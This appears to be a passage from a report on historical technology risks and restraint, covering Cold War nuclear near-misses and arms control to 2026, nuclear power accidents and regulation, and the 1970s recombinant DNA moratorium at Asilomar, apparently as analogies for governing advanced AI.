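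On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American sailors dropped small explosive charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and the air inside was hot and foul. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, later said that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, until Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him down. Other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of this account, including how close the captain came to firing. If Orlov was right, a nuclear launch may have been avoided partly because Arkhipov happened to be aboard B-59 rather than one of the other three submarines on the mission.

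On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but within minutes officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles.

Soviet satellites produced a similar false alarm on 26 September 1983, when sunlight reflected from clouds registered as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with so few missiles and he did not fully trust the new system. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors could have waited for ground radar, so the common claim that he saved the world probably goes too far. But his superiors would have had only a few minutes to decide, at a time when Soviet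 leaders feared a surprise attack.

Nobody can calculate a yearly probability of nuclear war from these incidents, because nobody knows how likely the last safeguard was to fail in each case. Independent sensors showed that the 1979 alarm was false and might well have done the same in 1983, so those two incidents were perhaps less close to war than they sound. The public record is also incomplete. Orlov's account of the torpedo became widely known only in 2002, forty years later, and governments may still be keeping other incidents secret.

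### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

The absence of any wartime use since 1945 gives another way to estimate the danger. Suppose that the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in war is the same every year, and call it *p*. Then:

chance of 81 years without use = (1 − *p*)^81

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.6 per cent. Any higher yearly risk would make such a long run even less likely, so 3.6 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound. Lower risks fit the record better, but they include some that are still worryingly high.

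| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely should now consider the lower figure only about twice as likely as the higher. Over the next century, however, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to a total risk of about 10 per cent, while a yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up to about 63 per cent.

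The risk of nuclear war has surely varied from year to year. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was right, there was still at least an even chance of avoiding war, so the peaceful outcome is poor evidence that he was exaggerating.

Survivor bias, a kind of selection effect, also distorts the record. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 2 per cent yearly risk of a nuclear war that kills everyone, about 195 would still have people in them after 81 years. If the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, about 922 would. In both cases, historians in the surviving worlds would find no such war in their past, however high the risk had been.

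Philosophers disagree about what survivors can conclude about the risk of nuclear war. Some think survivors learn nothing from being alive, because they could not have observed anything else. Others think survival is evidence of a lower risk, since more people survive when the risk is low. This dispute matters most for a war that would kill everyone. If B-59 had sunk an American ship and the fighting had stopped there, almost everyone would have lived to record it, so survivor bias barely affects estimates of the risk of limited use. A full nuclear war would fall between these cases, because it could kill billions of people but leave some to record it.

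Even if the risk was low, deterrence may not be the reason. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, although their opponents had none to retaliate with. Moral revulsion or the political consequences may have stopped them. Deterrence also does not always prevent fighting between nuclear powers. SIPRI reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and that both countries then took steps to avoid escalation.

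### Arms control in 2026

From 1972 a series of agreements limited American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear forces. The last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed each country at most 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they were still keeping to the limits, but neither could send inspectors to check.

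Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, offered to respect the limits for another year, but President Donald Trump turned him down. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, argued that the treaty left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. The criticism was fair, but letting the treaty lapse did not limit those weapons either. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than Russia's or America's.

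No new limits have replaced New START. In September, Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) said that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China. On 19 November the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no time frame (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). One small sign of movement was that President Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

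Some Cold War arrangements survive. The United States and Russia still have an agreement to notify each other of certain missile launches, and both run round-the-clock centres for urgent messages, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). These arrangements make another false alarm less dangerous but do not limit the number of weapons.

The NPT remains in force, but in May its members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of how it was working. The immediate obstacle was apparently wording about Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The older grievance is that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. They have cut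 the world's stock of warheads by more than 80 per cent from its peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but all nine nuclear-armed countries are now modernising their arsenals.

Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that 12,187 warheads remained in January 2026. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745, partly because they revised their estimate for Russia. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads. Even if it reached 1,000 by 2030, it would be only about a quarter the size of either the American or the Russian stockpile. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outnumber those dismantled each year, which would end a decline that began in the 1980s. The change will be harder to measure because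 the official figures that Russia and the United States used to declare under New START are no longer available.

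## Nuclear power: accidents, regulation and decline, 1954 to 2026

A nuclear power station runs the same kind of chain reaction as an atomic bomb, but at a steady rate, and uses the heat to make electricity. Governments promoted the technology eagerly in the 1950s, but by the end of the 1980s the United States, Germany and Italy were no longer starting new plants. People who think a society can turn away from a profitable technology cite this history, as do people who think fear leads to harmful regulation.

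### Early promise and the first rules

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed giving nuclear material to people who could "strip its military casing and adapt it to the arts of peace", according to Global Security Review's *Learning to Love the Atom Again* (2026). The next year Congress let private companies own reactors, and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". In the 1960s the AEC had a plan for a thousand American plants by 2000, according to Faster, Please's *The axis of US decline*. In 1973 the AEC still expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*.

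The first rules came before any serious accident at a commercial plant. In 1957 a study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and freed companies from any liability above the combined $560 million. The act guaranteed victims some compensation, but its main effect was to make companies willing to build, so a law passed in anticipation of accidents helped to spread the technology.

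The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics saw a conflict of interest, and in 1974 Congress split the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975.

By then opposition had been growing for over a decade. In the early 1960s local protesters blocked a plant planned for Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. German protests against a plant at Wyhl in the 1970s helped give rise to the Green Party. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power in four countries, attributes fear of the technology partly to its link with nuclear weapons and partly to a disproportionate dread of radioactivity.

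### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete, kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. People nearby received an average dose smaller than that of a chest X-ray. Official estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from zero to about one, although a few researchers think more radiation escaped.

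The NRC then required better training, evacuation plans and much more paperwork, and stationed its own inspectors at the plants. But the industry's decline had begun before the accident. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, largely because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive.

Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On 26 April 1986, operators testing a backup power system ran a reactor at low power with several safety systems switched off. In this design, the reaction sped up as cooling water turned to steam. When the operators pushed in the control rods to stop it, the graphite tips briefly increased the power further. The reactor exploded, and because it had no full containment building, the fire spread radioactive material across Europe for about ten days.

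Two workers died that night and 28 people died of radiation sickness within months. Estimates of the eventual toll range from about 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people, the figure of a group of UN agencies and governments, to the 93,000 published by Greenpeace. Another study projected 16,000 across Europe by 2065. Nobody can count these deaths, because they would be hidden among millions of ordinary cancers. Researchers calculate them instead:

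expected cancer deaths = number of people × average dose × risk per unit of dose

The risk of fatal cancer is usually estimated at about 5 per cent per sievert, a unit of radiation dose. If a million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert (one millisievert), the formula gives 50 deaths. It relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose, even at the smallest doses. Below a few millisieverts, it is very hard to tell whether radiation caused a cancer (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). Estimates of deaths from Chernobyl therefore depend heavily on whether they include the tiny doses that hundreds of millions of Europeans received.

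The Soviet Union modified its other reactors of the Chernobyl type, and the three remaining at Chernobyl itself kept running, the last until 2000. Italy had no reactors of that type, but 70 to 80 per cent of its voters took the anti-nuclear side on three referendum questions in 1987, and the country had closed all four of its nuclear plants by 1990.

At Fukushima in Japan, the reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. Their fuel still needed cooling, but a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the generators that powered the pumps. Three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings. The owner's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not raised its defences. The company's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, the same conflict of interest that the US Congress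 had removed in 1974.

The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident. AI Impacts cites projections of future deaths ranging from zero to a few hundred. The evacuation caused more than 2,000 deaths, many among elderly people moved out of hospitals and care homes. Japan shut down all its reactors, set up an independent regulator and has since restarted some of them. Germany, where about 250,000 people protested, closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months and the last three in April 2023.

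### How safety rules raised costs

If every dose of radiation carries some risk, lowering a dose does some good even when it is already within the legal limit. American operators must therefore keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Critics such as the engineer Jack Devanney argue that this duty has no fixed stopping point, because whatever the industry can afford starts to look reasonable. If a plant finds a way to save money, the regulator can ask it to spend the savings on more protection.

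In 1975 the NRC put a limit on this duty. It decided that equipment to reduce a plant's releases was worth buying if it cost less than $1,000 for every 10 millisieverts of one person's exposure it prevented. By the formula above, that is $2 million per death avoided, which after inflation is close to the value American agencies now put on a life. But the test applied only to releases, and construction accounts for most of a nuclear plant's cost.

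Changes to the rules during construction were especially expensive. After a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, the NRC wrote new fire rules, and builders of unfinished plants often had to redo work. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, because after Three Mile Island it needed an evacuation plan and the local authorities refused to take part in one. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts.

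*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the costs of 107 American plants. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of a unit of new capacity rose to about 2.15 times what it had been, whereas most technologies get cheaper as producers gain experience. For three of the four most common designs, the first plant built was the cheapest.

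They found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase in the cost of one common design between 1976 and 1987. A government database of the time listed many new safety rules, constant redesign and the resulting low morale as causes. Poor management also contributed. Workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, or because too many crews were trying to work in the same place.

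The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30 per cent of the rise to inspections and other safety checks that interrupted work, and roughly another 30 per cent to research and development, chiefly a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. They attributed most of the rest to falling productivity that did not result directly from any rule.

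The 30 per cent is not regulation's share of the cost of a whole plant, because the containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of the total. The figure also leaves out safety's part in the redesign. Still, the results count against the claim in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold. Rules probably caused a large part of the increase, and bad management made it worse. South Korea reportedly builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so high costs are not inherent in the technology, although there are few independent checks of the Korean figures.

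### Deaths from reactors and deaths from coal

Coal and gas kill people mainly through air pollution. AI Impacts uses estimates of deaths per terawatt-hour from Our World in Data, a statistics website. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 100,000 American homes use in a year. Most of the deaths counted in the nuclear figure come from the Fukushima evacuation, so the figure can include only a fraction of the deaths projected for Chernobyl. The table therefore adds three rough calculations that include those projections, assuming that the world's reactors have produced about 100,000 terawatt-hours so far.

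| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, Our World in Data's figure | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, with 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, with 16,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.2 |
| Nuclear, with 93,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 1 |
| Natural gas | 3 |
| Coal | 25 |

Even with Greenpeace's estimate, nuclear power is about three times safer than gas and 25 times safer than coal. The figure for coal is probably too high for modern plants with good filters, but those plants would have to be very clean to change the ranking.

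Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effects of Germany's reactor closures by training an algorithm on hourly data to predict how much each German power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that the closures cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost output, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. They estimated that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year, and put the total cost of the closures at $12 billion a year.

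These numbers may be too high. A second method, based on pollution monitors near the plants, gave half the health cost. The published version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), estimates the total at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

Closing reactors also removed some risk of an accident. There have been two accidents with very large releases of radioactive material, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At that rate, the ten German reactors that had closed by 2017 would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident each year. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost up to $750 billion. Avoiding a 1 in 1,000 chance of that is worth about $750 million a year, well below the lowest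 estimate of the closures' cost.

Most Germans supported the phase-out despite costs of this kind, with 81 per cent in favour in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that this is partly because a reactor accident is so visible, whereas nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station.

### Whether fear did more harm than reactors

If the estimate of 1,100 deaths a year is right, Germany's closures caused more deaths in four years than the UN-backed estimate of Chernobyl's total death toll. At half that rate, it would take about eight years. The claim that fear of reactors has done more harm than reactors is therefore plausible for Germany. It is weaker for the United States, where AI Impacts estimates that the lack of new plants causes thousands or tens of thousands of deaths a year. That estimate assumes lighter regulation would have made reactors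 cheap enough to replace a fifth of the country's electricity supply, but bad management and slow growth in demand were also holding them back.

Defenders of strict rules reply that reactors kill so few people because of the rules. AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* quotes Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety engineer who supports nuclear power, as saying that "it's safe because we make it safe" through licensing and learning from failures. The accidents support her view. Cores melted at both Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but only Three Mile Island kept nearly all of its radioactive material inside. Chernobyl, which had no full containment building, released far more than either.

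American plants already had containment buildings in the 1960s, before the steepest rise in costs. Their success is a good argument for the early rules, but it is weak evidence on whether the later ones were worth the money. Fukushima is a better argument for continuing to tighten rules, since a higher sea wall or generators on higher ground would probably have prevented the meltdowns. The rules as a whole have almost certainly saved lives, but some probably cost more than they were worth. Nobody seems to have measured each rule's effect well enough to say which.

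Nuclear power only partly supports the exaggeration inference. People overestimated its danger compared with coal, but they were right that a reactor could explode and contaminate a large area.

### Why some countries gave it up

France made a different choice from its neighbours, although they had the same technology and knew about the same accidents. After the 1973 oil crisis its government announced a huge building programme without a parliamentary debate, and by 2023 reactors supplied about 70 per cent of French electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power again in 2011, by 94 per cent. The German government decided to close its country's plants. No law in the United States banned new ones, but hardly anyone could afford to build them. AI Impacts concludes from these differences that political decisions can determine whether people use a technology, so its spread is not inevitable.

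AI Impacts also points to regulators' incentives: they take the blame if they approve a plant and it fails, but get little credit if it runs well and no blame for the pollution from a coal plant built in its place. Restrictions can also reinforce themselves, because companies that build fewer reactors learn less about building them cheaply and safely, and the high cost then discourages further orders.

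The same essay gives a reason to doubt that countries were resisting much temptation. The benefit of cleaner air is spread across millions of people, and no company can charge for it, so a utility that chose gas over nuclear power lost very little of that benefit itself. This makes the case weaker evidence that advanced AI will be contained. The restraint was also limited to some countries, while others, such as China, kept building reactors.

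### Faster licensing and the demand from data centres

Companies now have more to gain from nuclear power because AI data centres need a great deal of electricity. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor had closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and its owner now planned to restart it. Google made a similar deal in 2025 for the closed Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. That year the NRC also cleared the way for Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan, to restart. Jamison (2026) argues in *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* that American ambitions in AI and manufacturing will fail without abundant electricity.

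Congress passed a law in 2024 to make licensing more efficient. President Donald Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and set deadlines for its decisions. The NRC has since made or proposed several changes:

- **Test data:** in October 2026 it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse results from military and Energy Department reactor projects when they apply for a commercial licence. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics fear this could bypass independent civilian oversight, which the NRC denies.
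- **Hearings:** a rule of 3 November sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
- **Outside experts:** a rule published on 17 November would limit an advisory committee on reactor safety, which dates from 1957, to the reviews that the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) adds that the committee would also lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.
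- **Radiation:** the NRC has proposed dropping ALARA while keeping the legal dose limits. The proposal was still pending in late August, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the end of ALARA to change little at existing plants but to help companies that design new, smaller reactors (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). If he is right, ALARA adds little to the cost of running today's plants. Faster licensing may not make new plants cheap. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at two recent American projects poured concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, a problem that changes to hearings will not fix.

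The new rules also increase the NRC's workload while it is losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* objects that nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years and cannot safely keep pace with AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that public opposition could return if the communities near new plants carry all the risks.

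Demand for electricity probably explains the reversal better than new evidence about radiation does, since scientists are still unsure about the effects of low doses. American limits on nuclear power lasted for decades partly because few companies stood to gain much by removing them. The limits began to loosen once some of the world's richest companies wanted more reactors.

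## The moratorium on gene splicing and its aftermath, 1973 to 2026

The United States tightened its reactor rules mainly after something had gone wrong, but rules for gene splicing came before any known injury, because the biologists who developed the technique asked for them. In July 1974 they halted some of their own experiments, and two years later the US government issued detailed safety rules. The epidemics they feared have not happened, though it is less clear how much the halt and the rules helped prevent them.

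### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

The technical name for spliced DNA is recombinant DNA. By 1973 the usual way to make and copy it had four steps:

1. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA wherever a certain short sequence occurs, leaving ends that stick to one another.
2. The biologist uses it to cut both the foreign DNA and a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, then mixes the two.
3. Some of the foreign pieces stick to the opened plasmids, and a second enzyme seals the joins.
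4. Bacteria take up the new rings and copy them as they multiply.

Biologists call this cloning a gene, which is quite different from cloning a whole animal or person.

Alarm about gene splicing began before the method was complete. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy them for research. In the summer of 1971 she described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, objected at once because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. He feared that bacteria carrying a cancer gene might infect a laboratory worker and then spread, so he urged Berg to stop.

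Berg saw no real danger at first, but he could not be certain his staff were safe, and he suspended the work that winter. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Mertz had already dropped her project, partly because of her doubts about genetic engineering in general. In June 1972 she found a very efficient way to join SV40 to a plasmid, then sterilised the result instead of putting it into bacteria. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the American debate, credits Berg's team with getting SV40 into *E. coli*, but according to Yi nobody in the laboratory tried. Berg later tested his staff for antibodies to SV40, and every test was positive, though nobody was ill. They had evidently been exposed to the virus without bacteria carrying it.

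Berg's group lost its lead because it held back. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) joined two bacterial plasmids and got *E. coli* to copy the result. By October, working with another of Berg's students, John Morrow, they had done the same with frog DNA.

### From two letters to a set of rules

Boyer announced the first of these results at a conference in June 1973. Some of the scientists there were worried, so the organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy asked Berg for advice, and he and ten colleagues replied with an open letter in *Science* in July 1974.

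In the letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or resistance or toxins that their strain did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid

For experiments that spliced animal DNA into bacteria, the 1974 letter "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" called only for careful thought beforehand. It acknowledged that its recommendations were based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that following them might prevent some worthwhile research from ever happening.

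Some scientists thought caution would do too much harm. At an earlier meeting on laboratory safety, Francis Black of Yale had argued that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research would save. His argument works only if the deaths stop at five or ten, but Pollack was worried about an infection that would spread.

The moratorium, or agreed temporary halt, lasted until about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, in February 1975. Most were scientists, but there were also lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, to resume most of the work and match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines in July 1976. These used "containment" in the biologist's sense of keeping an organism inside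 the laboratory. National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the levels:

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard laboratory practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
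| EK1 | K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside |
| EK3 | The same, with its safety confirmed by feeding it to animals |

Each experiment received a P level and an EK level. The reasoning is easier to follow as a product of four chances, each of which assumes that the previous step has happened:

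chance of harm = escape × survival outside × foreign DNA working in a person × disease

The P levels reduced the first chance, and the EK levels reduced the second. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so if somebody spilled a millilitre of an EK2 strain, roughly ten would survive. In 1976 nobody had a good estimate of the last two chances.

That summer the argument spread beyond scientists. Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. The city council halted P3 and P4 work for several months and asked a panel of residents for advice. The panel included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor in the heating-oil business, but no molecular biologists. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council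 made the recommendation law in February. The National Library of Medicine's history says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law. That is correct for Congress, but the Cambridge law is an exception.

### Testing the worst case on mice

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH tested what would happen if the precautions failed. They used polyoma, a mouse virus related to SV40. A tiny dose infects a mouse, and a blood test for antibodies reveals the infection. The team spliced the virus's complete DNA into plasmids, put the plasmids into a weakened strain of *E. coli*, and fed or injected the live bacteria into mice. If a gut bacterium could pass on a virus this way, these mice should have caught it.

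The team published the results in *Science* in March 1979. The live bacteria infected none of the mice. Purified plasmids did not infect them either, unless the researchers first cut the virus DNA out. A companion experiment used a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to carry the DNA. Material containing two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end did infect some of the mice when injected, though far less readily than polyoma itself does. A mouse cell can recover a complete virus from a double copy, but not easily from a single copy cut open and spliced into other DNA.

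Splicing the virus into a bacterium had therefore made it much less dangerous than the ordinary virus, which researchers already handled under lighter precautions. Critics replied, with some justification, that the double copies showed a new route of infection, but that route was inefficient. The experiments covered only one virus and one weakened bacterial strain, so they could not show what other genes would do.

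The rules had also delayed this test of whether they were needed, because the test required a P4 laboratory. In 1977 Time's *DOOMSDAY* described one being prepared, a sealed white trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH grounds. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, complains in his memoir that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Still, the test avoided the Collingridge dilemma by measuring a danger before much of the technology was in use. This was possible because a sealed laboratory could contain the worst case.

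The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978, before the mouse results appeared in print, so those results cannot fully explain the change. Specialists had concluded in 1977 that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic strain. Biologists had also discovered that most animal genes contain stretches called introns, which bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium was unlikely to make a working animal protein by accident. In January 1980 the NIH moved most experiments with K-12 down to P1.

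### Self-government, false alarm or narrow agenda

Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that Asilomar has become a byword for scientists reaching agreement on a difficult subject. Vermeer treats it as a success for voluntary restraint and repeats Berg's claim that university and industry laboratories universally observed the moratorium. No open breach is known, and Boyer and Cohen signed the 1974 letter although they had more to lose from it than almost anyone.

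"Self-government" describes the moratorium better than it describes what followed. From 1976 the NIH, a government agency, enforced rules on researchers who depended on its money. In 1977 a UCSF researcher working on the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory kept studying the resulting bacteria for weeks after discovering the breach before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory around this time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without permission. The NIH cut his grants, which probably deterred others more than an appeal to professional duty would have.

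The case for a false alarm rests on what happened after most of the rules were dropped by the early 1980s. Laboratories all over the world have since cloned genes under ordinary conditions without causing the epidemic that Pollack feared. The strict rules lasted only a few years, so they cannot explain why no such epidemic has occurred in the more than forty years since. The origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute, but even if it came from a laboratory, the cause would be work on a dangerous virus, not routine cloning in a weakened gut bacterium. For routine gene splicing, then, the exaggeration inference is right. Some of the organisers of Asilomar seem to have reached the same view, because in 1980 and 1981 they were among those who wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary.

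Stopping in 1974 to learn the size of an unknown danger still looks reasonable, particularly since the danger might have been large. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee that oversaw the guidelines, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that nobody then had a firm basis for estimating the harm. He thinks the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most. But Asilomar is weak evidence that restraint prevents disasters, because there was probably no disaster to prevent.

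A third group of critics thinks the organisers kept the hardest subjects off the agenda. When David Baltimore opened the conference, he excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, considers these exclusions essential to the political aim of supporting the NIH's plan for voluntary controls.

The critics' case is strongest on weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Baltimore later said that he and his colleagues had believed "somewhat naively" that everyone would respect it (quoted in Jacobsen, 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*). The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but was secretly expanding its weapons programme.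 Five Soviet scientists came to Asilomar and joined the consensus, while weapons scientists at home went on to breed antibiotic resistance into the bacteria that cause plague and tularaemia, which is close to the first type of experiment on Berg's list. A longer discussion in California would probably not have stopped them, since the treaty had no inspections and the programme was secret. But the claim that restraint was universal can apply only to scientists who published their work.

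Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, but most participants in the safety talks did not know. Berg knew and worried that publicity would derail the talks. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), an organiser who knew about the application kept quiet because the news would make the meeting look like a way to lift the moratorium and start making money. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress never extended them to cover companies, although many followed them voluntarily.

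Stanford argued that it could use its patent licences to make companies obey the guidelines, but Yi finds little evidence that this worked. The guidelines did influence Genentech, however. They required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human insulin gene, so the company had chemists build an artificial gene instead, which also avoided the risk of copying unknown human DNA. Here a rule clearly pushed a technology towards a safer method, even if the danger was smaller than people thought.

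The organisers also excluded people who wanted to ask whether the public had agreed to the research. They did not invite Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. Asking the public need not have stopped the research, though the organisers may have feared that the discussion would never end. The residents of Cambridge took about half a year to reach a decision that most biologists could accept.

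### Why the halt held

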